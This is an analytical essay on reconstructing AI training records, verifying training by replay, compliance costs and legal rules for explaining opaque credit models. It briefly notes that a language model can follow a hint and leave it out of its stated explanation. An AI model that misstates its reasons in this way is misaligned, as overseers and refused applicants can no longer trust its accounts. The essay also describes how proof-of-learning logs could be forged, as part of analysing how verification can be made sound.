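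In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent reconstructed the documentation of BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that OpenAI used for its first GPT model and Google used for BERT, an early language model. The researchers who assembled BookCorpus had published little about its contents, so Bandy and Vincent worked from the original paper, surviving files and the website that had offered the books. The collection supposedly contained 11,038 books, but they found only 7,185 different ones, because 2,930 books appeared more than once. Romance novels were heavily overrepresented, and hundreds of books had terms that should have ruled out free redistribution.

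Two people could do this because the files still existed, but they could not tell from the files whether anyone had noticed the duplicates or decided to leave them in.

C4 was harder to rebuild, but rebuilding it revealed more. Google made the dataset in 2019 by filtering one month of Common Crawl, and at first published the code instead of the text. According to the code's documentation, building the dataset required downloading about seven terabytes and about 335 processor-days of filtering. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, the filtering would cost about $400.

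Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a rebuilt copy of Google's C4 dataset in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They found a surprising amount of text from patents and US military websites, along with test questions used to evaluate language models. They also examined the pages that Google's filter had removed for containing any word on a list of offensive terms. The filter had removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those classified as white-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, less than a third were mainly sexual.

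The loan applicant's lawyer might ask this kind of question about the applicant's dialect. Dodge and colleagues could answer it for C4 because the filtering code and the unfiltered pages were both still available. If a developer filters its own crawl and deletes the rejected pages, the code alone is not enough to answer it.

### Searching the data in a lawsuit

A company's opponents in court have less freedom to search its training data than researchers have with a public dataset. In the New York Times lawsuit, OpenAI gave the publishers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for their articles. The publishers told the court in November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. OpenAI's engineers then erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the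 material, but without its folder structure and many file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. They said they had to redo a week's work.

The publishers' lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the search records on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested, and denied that any files were lost. The training data were apparently intact throughout, but losing an investigation's records can be expensive even if the evidence survives. Little of what the searches found is public. At an assumed $400 an hour, the 150 hours of searching would have cost $60,000, excluding OpenAI's staff and computing costs. That is a minimum for the early part of one search, not an estimate of the cost of reconstructing a model's development.

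OpenAI no longer has two collections of books, known as "books1" and "books2", that it used to train GPT-3. When authors who sued the company wanted to examine them, OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had stopped using the collections in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because nobody was using them. The two researchers who assembled them had left the company. The plaintiffs have since fought to obtain internal messages about the deletion. Those messages may now be among the best remaining evidence of what the collections contained.

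In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic could not rely on fair use for the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded to build a permanent library. To work out which authors had a claim, the parties had to produce a list of works by removing duplicates and matching the books to standard book numbers and US copyright registrations. The list had about 465,000 works at a hearing in early September 2025 and later grew to 482,460.

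The list was feasible largely because the two main pirate libraries came with catalogues. An author's chance of joining the case therefore depended partly on how well the books had been catalogued. Alsup left out a smaller collection, Books3, partly because its poorer cataloguing would have made the books and their owners harder to identify.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per listed work before legal fees. This sum settles claims about the copies, and compiling the list could have cost a tiny fraction of it. The list records the works that Anthropic downloaded, and a company does not necessarily train a model on everything it downloads.

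If the training data are gone, the model may still contain traces of them. If it reproduces a long passage word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data. Researchers have also tried to identify other training documents by checking whether a model predicts them unusually well, a method called membership inference. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues found that such methods barely beat guessing in most of their tests, so a developer could not use them to rebuild a lost list of websites.

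### Recovering the decisions

Programmers use version-control software that saves each change to the code with a date, an author and usually a short message. An investigator can often find out who changed the quality cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 and on what day. But the message might just be "update filter", and to find the reason she would have to look for test results, presentations and chat messages from the days before the change.

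Code does not record some of the important decisions made while training a model. In 2022, Meta published the logbook that its engineers kept while they trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and the engineers also changed settings when training became unstable. An outsider with only the original settings file would misunderstand how the model was trained.

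Google's paper on its PaLM model, also from 2022, describes a similar problem. The loss jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped between 200 and 500 batches of data. A batch is the group of passages that the program uses for one adjustment of the parameters. The remedy worked, but the engineers also found evidence that the skipped batches were not to blame, because the loss did not jump when they trained on those batches from a different checkpoint. An investigator who found only a list of skipped batches could easily assume that the data were faulty.

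Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but people remember decisions differently once they know how things turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who knew the outcome of an event overestimated how predictable it had been. An engineer who now knows that a filter removed a dialect may sincerely remember worrying about it at the time, even if they didn't. An investigator can reduce the problem by interviewing engineers separately, before showing them later results, and comparing their accounts with messages from the time. The reconstructed file should also distinguish reasons written down during development from reasons remembered in 2027.

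Staff also leave, and companies are sold. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a 2026 prospectus for investors, lists "loss of knowledge" among the possible effects of integrating acquired businesses. The passage concerns business risk in general, but an engineer who leaves during a merger may take the only account of a training decision with her.

### Replaying the training

If a developer kept its checkpoints, data and settings, someone else can check parts of the training by repeating them. Hengrui Jia and colleagues turned this idea into a formal method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted to let a company prove that it had trained a model it claimed to own, or let a customer check that a contractor had done the training it charged for. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also mentions regulators as possible users.

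The developer keeps a log during training. It contains checkpoints, the data used between them, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the checkpoint in the log. The step passes if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

θᵢ is the starting checkpoint, xᵢ is the data, and g is the training procedure, so g(θᵢ, xᵢ) is the verifier's result. θᵢ₊₁ is the next checkpoint in the log. The function d measures the distance between two sets of parameters, and ε is the largest distance the verifier accepts.

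The verifier cannot set the tolerance ε to zero, because different chips round numbers differently. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), ε has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately with different random choices. For example, if repeating the same steps on another machine gives a distance of up to 0.02, and two separate training runs end up 50 apart, a tolerance of 0.1 would look safe.

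A forger can still exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences. Suppose he has stolen a finished model and wants to show that he trained it. He picks random parameters at a distance of 50 from the finished ones and records a straight line between the two as 501 equal steps, each just under 0.1 long. He also claims that his training adjustments were so small that they hardly changed the parameters. When the verifier repeats a step, the parameters barely move, so her result is within 0.1 of the next checkpoint. All 501 steps therefore pass, even though no training took place.

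A careful verifier would be suspicious of such tiny adjustments and could limit them. However, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* presents attacks that work under many verification settings and take much less computation than earlier ones. In it, Jia and co-authors conclude that nobody can design a provably secure version of the method without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

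A provider of a legacy model has little reason to falsely claim that it trained the model. It has more reason to hide what it trained the model on, and a log may not reveal that either. The training program adjusts the parameters according to the average effect of the passages in a batch. Three passages that would move a parameter by 1, 3 and 5 units have the same average effect as three others that would move it by 2, 3 and 4 units. The provider could replace the first batch with the second in the log, and the verifier would get the same result.

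*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses this possibility to argue that a model's parameters cannot show whether a developer has removed a document's influence. An auditor has to check the developer's procedure instead. If the Commission had required providers to make legacy models unlearn data, it would have had trouble checking whether they had done so.

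*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* applies the same idea to disputes about training data. If someone claims that a model was trained on her data, the developer can construct a valid-looking log in which it was not. The experiments used small image classifiers. To replace a newspaper's articles throughout the log of a large language model, a developer would have to find substitutes for a vast number of batches, each matching across billions of parameters instead of one. This may take too much computation to be practical, but nobody seems to have established how hard it is at that size.

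A developer can make forgery much harder by giving an outsider hashes (short codes calculated from files) of its data, data order and checkpoints during training. The developer would then have to forge the log before it knew which documents anyone would ask about. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed this approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model predicts passages unusually well just after training on them, so they also used checkpoints to test whether the logged data were plausible. Their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

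Most legacy models probably have no such hashes. A successful replay of such a model would show that the surviving record is consistent with the model. That would be strong evidence against accidental errors, such as a missing restart or the wrong version of a dataset, but weaker evidence against deliberate fraud.

### What a replay would cost

As an illustration, suppose a developer used 10^26 operations to train a model on chips that each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

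10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Repeating the whole run would cost about $139 million, and repeating 1% of it about $1.4 million. For the model in the first section, whose run used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the same calculation gives about $17 million for the whole run and $170,000 for 1%.

How much the verifier learns from replaying 1% of the training depends on how the developer spaced the checkpoints and how much of the log is wrong. Suppose the checkpoints divide the training into 1,000 equal segments, and the verifier replays ten chosen at random. If the log is wrong in 100 segments, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 65%. If it is wrong in only one, the chance is 1%.

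If the training run were divided into 10,000 shorter segments, the verifier could replay 100 of them for the same price. She would almost certainly find an error that affects a tenth of the run, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with 300 billion parameters, each checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 4.2 terabytes, so 10,000 of them take 42,000 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them would cost $840,000 a month.

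The $1.4 million estimate leaves out the cost of engineers to get old software working again. The verifier may also be unable to rent the original type of chip, and a newer type may round numbers differently. But she can save money by replaying only the segments that matter to the dispute, such as the days around an unexplained jump in the loss.

### Published estimates of the AI Act's costs

The best-known cost estimates predate the Act and concern high-risk systems. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of compliance for a system developed for €170,000.

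| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, while documentation and record-keeping come to less than 3%. At an assumed €50 an hour, €4,390 pays for about 88 hours of work. That might be enough for a small credit tool if the engineers take notes as they go, but it would cover little of the work if they had to interview former colleagues and search old messages.

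The study also estimated that a company without a quality management system (the procedures a firm uses to control its work) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Commission's own impact assessment gave a lower figure, about €6,000 to €7,000 per system, for the requirements in the table. Much of the difference probably depends on how much of this work companies would do anyway.

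Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, gave much more alarming figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Nearly all of the €400,000 matches the upper estimate for setting up and running a quality management system.

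Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. Renda was defending his own study, but the objection is sound, because applying the cost of a high-risk system to all AI spending greatly exaggerates the total. Mueller's figure for a single small business is easier to defend, as long as the business has no quality management system and pays the highest price for one.

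These estimates do not establish what reconstruction would cost. The 2021 draft had no rules on general-purpose models, so the study could not estimate the cost of documenting one. It also assumed that companies would prepare their files while building their systems. A provider that claims a disproportionate burden will therefore have to produce its own estimate, and the AI Office will have few published figures to compare it with.

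Companies' statements to investors do not fill this gap. SpaceX's prospectus lists the EU AI Act among laws that could "increase the costs and burdens" to its AI business and its customers, delay products, force it to change or drop features, and reduce the number of new competitors and customers. The passage gives no cost figure and does not mention training records. Prospectuses list many risks, partly to protect the company from investor lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects compliance to be expensive.

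### When keeping records is cheaper

A developer that is about to train a new model can compare the cost of keeping a record with the expected cost of not having it. Recording pays if

k < p[R + (1 − q)L]

Here k is the cost of recording the information now, and p is the chance that somebody will later ask for it. R is the cost of reconstructing it, q is the share that reconstruction would recover, and L is the developer's loss if all of it is missing. That loss could include fines, a lost contract or a weaker position in court.

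Another example, again with invented figures, is recording the reasons for 200 design choices. If each note takes 15 minutes and an engineer costs $150 an hour, recording them all costs $7,500. Reconstructing them later takes five hours each, which costs $150,000 in total, and recovers 30% of the information. If having none of the information would cost the company $1 million, the right-hand side is p × ($150,000 + 0.7 × $1 million), or p × $850,000. Recording therefore pays if the chance of being asked is above about 0.9%. For a large model on the EU market, the chance is surely higher, because regulators can request the rationale for key design choices.

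The result for checkpoints is different. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of the 300-billion-parameter model for ten years at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $10 million. Without them, the developer would have to repeat the whole run for $139 million, so the formula seems to favour keeping them if p is above about 7%. But this assumes the developer would repeat the run, and any company would accept a loss of $1 million rather than spend $139 million to avoid it.

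The formula needs a correction for such cases, because a developer will attempt reconstruction only if R is less than qL, the loss it would prevent. Otherwise, recording pays only if k < pL. With a loss of $1 million, storing the 1,000 checkpoints for $10 million can never pay. Storing 50 of them in a slow archive at a tenth of a cent per gigabyte a month would cost about $25,000 over ten years, which pays if p is above 2.5%. But each segment would then cover a fiftieth of the run and cost about $2.8 million to replay.

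These results assume that the record would help the company. But a list of downloaded books helps the authors who are suing, and a message about a known bias helps a regulator. A developer that expects its records to be used against it may see missing information as an advantage, in which case L is negative and even free recording is not worthwhile. Fines for incomplete documentation and court penalties for destroying evidence change this calculation.

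The EU's allowance for gaps reduces L for legacy models. This does little to discourage record-keeping during their original training, because that training is already over, but it may make providers less careful with the records that survive. The notice includes no such allowance for newer models, so their providers cannot count on the Commission to accept a gap that a 15-minute note would have prevented.

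## What the law should require when full explanation is impossible

Nobody can give a regulator a complete explanation of a large model, and Suzuki and Wang proved that one would be too long for anyone to read. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what to require instead. They could bar these models from decisions for which companies must give people reasons, accept good test results in place of reasons, require as much explanation as is feasible and useful, or require records and let outsiders inspect them.

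### Barring opaque models from some decisions

The best-known argument for a bar comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist, wants companies to use interpretable models, whose workings a person can read directly, as with a points score. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve true reasons for decisions that could seriously harm them.
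2. The usual way to explain an opaque model is to build a simpler one that imitates it, and the imitation can give the same answers for different reasons.
3. For most such decisions, an interpretable model predicts about as well.
4. Companies should therefore not use an opaque model for these decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a simple model that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

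COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, yet three rules predict arrests about as well on data from one Florida county. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see that these rules treat young men differently from young women, and can object. Short rules are also easier to apply correctly. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps the formula secret, so it illustrates the harm of secrecy better than the harm of complexity.

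The third premise is the most disputed. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained models on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, and tested them on later loans. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model with one that adds up a separate curve for each factor. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable and tests it on seven datasets. The table includes two of these: the one where logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted factors, came closest to the best opaque model, and the one where it fell furthest behind.

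| Test | Best opaque model | Logistic regression | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans (AUC) | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.674 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (AUC) | 0.917 | – | 0.900 |
| *XNNTab*, smallest gap (F1) | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| *XNNTab*, largest gap (F1) | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.955 |

For loans, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so random guessing scores 0.5. F1 measures how well a model identifies each category, and a perfect score is 1.

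The loss depends on the task. There was none on the Lending Club loans, although Schwartz and colleagues did not try hard to optimise the models they compared. In the last row, logistic regression was nearly useless, but the new network almost matched the opaque model. An ordinary decision tree also scored 0.932, which matters because some people would not call any neural network interpretable. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven interpretable methods with seven common ones on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". Lenders already rely heavily on simple models. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced logistic regression in regulated consumer lending.

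An interpretable model can also make mistakes easier to find. One of Schwartz and colleagues' models treated people with high salaries and small loans as more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. The researchers could see this odd pattern in the model, and leaving out all such combinations of factors lowered one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4%.

All of these tests used data in tables, whereas the bank's language model reads 9,000 words of text. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the data included free-text repair tickets and cable records from the 1890s. The most accurate models were simple ones, built on meaningful factors that the team had extracted from this material. The bank could similarly have the language model extract facts from the file, then use a points score to rate them. Nobody could fully explain the extraction,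 but an officer could check an extracted fact, such as "three months in current job", against the payslips.

Rudin's rule would still require someone to show that no interpretable model is as accurate, and a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to look hard for an interpretable one. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which the company must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This rule would be easy to game. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A company could therefore try one unsuitable method and truthfully report that it did badly. Letting outsiders build competing models on the same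 data would help, if the company can share the data without exposing its customers.

### Requiring proof of performance

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a general preference for explainable models would harm patients. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. Patients need a medical tool to give correct results, above all.
2. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is weaker evidence that something works than a careful trial.
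3. Choosing a less accurate tool because people can explain it leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.
4. The law should therefore require evidence that a tool works for a specific use, and not an explanation of how it works.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. By contrast, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed it was false.

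Rudin's supporters and London draw different lessons from a well-known case. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Their death rate was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who could go home might therefore have been deadly. Rudin's supporters point out that a doctor could spot this problem by reading an interpretable model. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the error would be to use it for a different decision without testing it for that use.

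London calls the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice." In response, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* points out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. This preference also affects results, because an accurate tool does no good if doctors ignore it. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

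The argument is weaker for loans. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, but a bank can profit from a model that wrongly refuses some good borrowers. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records leave out the mistakes that matter most to those applicants. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants the model rates as poor risks, though some of them would default.

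Good average results also give a wrongly refused applicant no way to correct the mistake. Suppose that among 1,000 people who would repay, an opaque model wrongly refuses 80 and an interpretable one refuses 100. If 30 of those 100 find an error in the reasons they were given and get the decision reversed, 70 wrong refusals remain, so the less accurate model does better overall. If only ten succeed, 90 remain and the opaque model is still better. A test of the models alone would not count these reversals.

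Supporters of performance testing could respond by adding a right to have a person reassess the file from the beginning, which would catch some errors without any explanation of the model. But the applicant would still have to argue against a decision without knowing what counted against her. That difficulty led the EU's highest court to require an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet.

### Requiring feasible and useful explanations

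A third approach accepts that explanations will be incomplete and requires the ones that help:

1. A complete explanation of a large model is out of reach.
2. A partial explanation can still be accurate and help someone do a particular thing, such as contest a refusal.
3. If the law demands more than companies can find out, they will either invent reasons or give up useful models.
4. The law should therefore name the purpose of each explanation and require whatever feasible explanation serves it.

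Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, supports the first two premises with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts. The map is perfectly accurate but useless, because a map has to leave things out to help anyone. In medicine, the Hastings Center piece *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. That argument concerns professionals who can weigh an approximation against their own knowledge, which a loan applicant usually can't do.

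The approach depends on who decides what is feasible. If companies decide for themselves, they will tend to find expensive explanations infeasible. The AI Act already applies a feasibility standard to another duty, marking AI-generated content. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) objects that it is unclear who determines feasibility, by what standard, and at what point in a system's life. South Korea's duty to explain high-impact AI leaves similar questions open.

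A cost estimate can make it easier to check a claim that testing is infeasible. Suppose the bank tests ten versions of each refused application and runs each version 20 times. At about 12,000 tokens per application, the 200 runs use about 2.4 million tokens and cost about $7, assuming a price of $3 per million tokens. The bank could hardly call this infeasible for a €15,000 loan, though preparing ten consistent versions might cost more than running them.

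Like South Korea's clause, the standard could reward companies for choosing opaque models. Regulators could avoid this by comparing the chosen model with available alternatives that worked about as well. The company would then have to show that the more opaque model was worth the loss of explanation, which brings this approach close to Rudin's.

If lawmakers tied the standard to the best available methods, it would rise as interpretability research improves. But it could also fall, because recent models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning. Companies might also publish less of their research on explanation if each success created a new duty. A fixed minimum, such as rerunning every refused application with certain changes, would prevent the standard from falling, and regulators could add to it as methods improve.

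### Requiring records and outside inspection

Explanations of individual outputs do not cover everything that can go wrong in building a model. The case for records and inspection rests on that gap:

1. A developer may have used data unlawfully, skipped a test or ignored a bad result, and an explanation of an output may reveal none of this.
2. The developer holds nearly all the evidence and may lose it or have a reason to hide it.
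3. Independent inspectors can check confidential material that the public cannot see.
4. The law should therefore require developers to keep records as they work, and give independent inspectors access to them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessments of safety and security at the leading AI companies. Inspectors might start with policies and organisation charts, but they would learn much more about what a company actually does if they could also interview staff and see test results and code.

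Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out the main objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), a critique of transparency as an ideal. They argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. A company can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find, and a system may change after someone has inspected it. They suggest examining how a system works with the people and institutions around it, not only its internals.

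*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers' frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. An inspector could confirm that a company had followed such a framework without learning whether its model was safe.

Inspection can be worthwhile even when no one fully understands the model, because inspectors can use the records to decide what to test. For example, if the records show that a filter removed most of a dialect from the training data, inspectors can test how well the model handles that dialect. The records are more useful if inspectors can order such tests than if they only check that every form is complete.

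Companies object that records contain trade secrets and could help people steal or attack their models. These are good reasons to restrict publication, but weaker reasons to refuse confidential inspection, especially on the company's own computers. When an inspection is confidential, though, the public has to trust the inspector, and a developer that chooses and pays its own inspector can pick a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

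The burden on small firms is harder to avoid. Exempting them would help start-ups, but a small company can sell a credit tool that affects thousands of people. For loans, a threshold based on the number of people affected would make more sense than one based on revenue or computing power.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should not demand a much deeper kind of explanation from a machine than we accept from a person. When a judge or loan officer explains a decision, we accept the considerations she gives as her reasons and don't ask what happened in her brain.

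People are unreliable about their own reasons. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. A language model does much the same when it follows a hint and leaves the hint out of its explanation.

The comparison with a loan officer is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a model's computation. It does not show that the model's stated reasons are good enough, because the same evidence gives us grounds to distrust the loan officer's stated reasons.

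A manager can ask a loan officer whether she would have refused a man with the same record, check her answer against her other decisions, and discipline her if she lied. The bank can put the same question to a language model, but punishing the model would achieve nothing. The bank can still be held responsible for using it. The bank can also test the model by giving it the same file 200 times with small changes, which wouldn't work with an officer because she would remember the first version.

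A stronger reason for treating models differently from loan officers is that a model's errors can affect applicants at every bank that uses it, while an officer's prejudice affects only the files she handles. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant has a 0.1% chance of being refused by all three. If all three use the same model and it makes the same errors every time, the chance is 10%. This can justify more testing for a widely used model than for any one officer, even if lenders must give applicants the same kind of reasons in both cases, as US credit law already requires.

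### Policy positions in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have mostly combined these approaches. The AI Act relies heavily on records and inspection but adds a right to an explanation, and the GDPR requires an explanation for automated decisions. None of the main EU or US rules on credit bans models simply for being opaque. The European Banking Authority came close to Rudin's view in its 2023 work on the models banks use to calculate their capital. Schwartz and colleagues report that it recommended against overly complex models where simpler ones give similar results.

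In the United States, federal policy on lending has moved the other way, and the consumer bureau has withdrawn its two circulars on AI and credit. For the most advanced models, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, describes a rough consensus forming but continued disagreement over definitions and scope. In Europe, the consumer group BEUC wants the existing rules to give individuals fuller explanations, and the campaign group Open Future wants them to produce more precise disclosure of training data.

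Anthropic's position changed within a year. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed that the largest developers publish their safety procedures and test results, with sensitive material redacted. It also proposed making it illegal for companies to lie about following their own procedures. It opposed rigid government standards because testing methods go out of date within months. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which took a similar approach.

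By June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Amodei explains why in an essay with the same title. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them, while disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. Amodei thinks that evidence has now arrived, above all in the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find serious security flaws in software. He compares AI models to aircraft and calls for mandatory outside testing, with the government able to block a model that fails.

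The new proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It would therefore do little for someone refused a loan, and it explicitly leaves consumer protection to the states. It does not depend on anyone being able to explain a model. In that respect, Anthropic has moved towards London's view that regulators should require evidence from tests.

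*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". US legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

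### The refused loan under each rule

Suppose the loan officer simply followed the language model's rating, and the bank's reruns correctly indicate that the applicant's writing style helped to lower it.

| Rule | May the bank use the model? | What the applicant receives | Who might discover the effect of her writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on opaque models | Not if an interpretable model predicts as well | Reasons taken directly from her score | Nobody needs to, because the points score ignores it |
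| Proof of performance | Yes, if it passes the tests | No reasons, but perhaps a reassessment | Testers, if they compare applicants by writing style |
| Feasible explanation | Yes, unless a more explainable model does about as well | Reasons the bank has tested, such as her short time in the job | The bank, if the rule makes it test for style |
| Records and inspection | Yes | Nothing directly | An inspector who orders the right test |

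The ban would not get this applicant her loan, because she scored 135 points and needed 150. It would help someone who wrote the same text but had slightly better finances, because she would have enough points but the language model might reject her.

The outcomes differ more if the bank made a simple mistake. Suppose she had been in her job for three years, but a clerk typed the wrong start date. Under the bar, her reasons would include "time in current job: 3 months". She could send in her contract to have the date corrected, which would give her at least the 150 points she needs. A feasible explanation would work almost as well if it included the figure the bank had used. Proof of performance would not reveal the error, so she would have to hope that whoever reassessed the file noticed it. An inspection of the developer's records would find nothing wrong, because the bank made the mistake.
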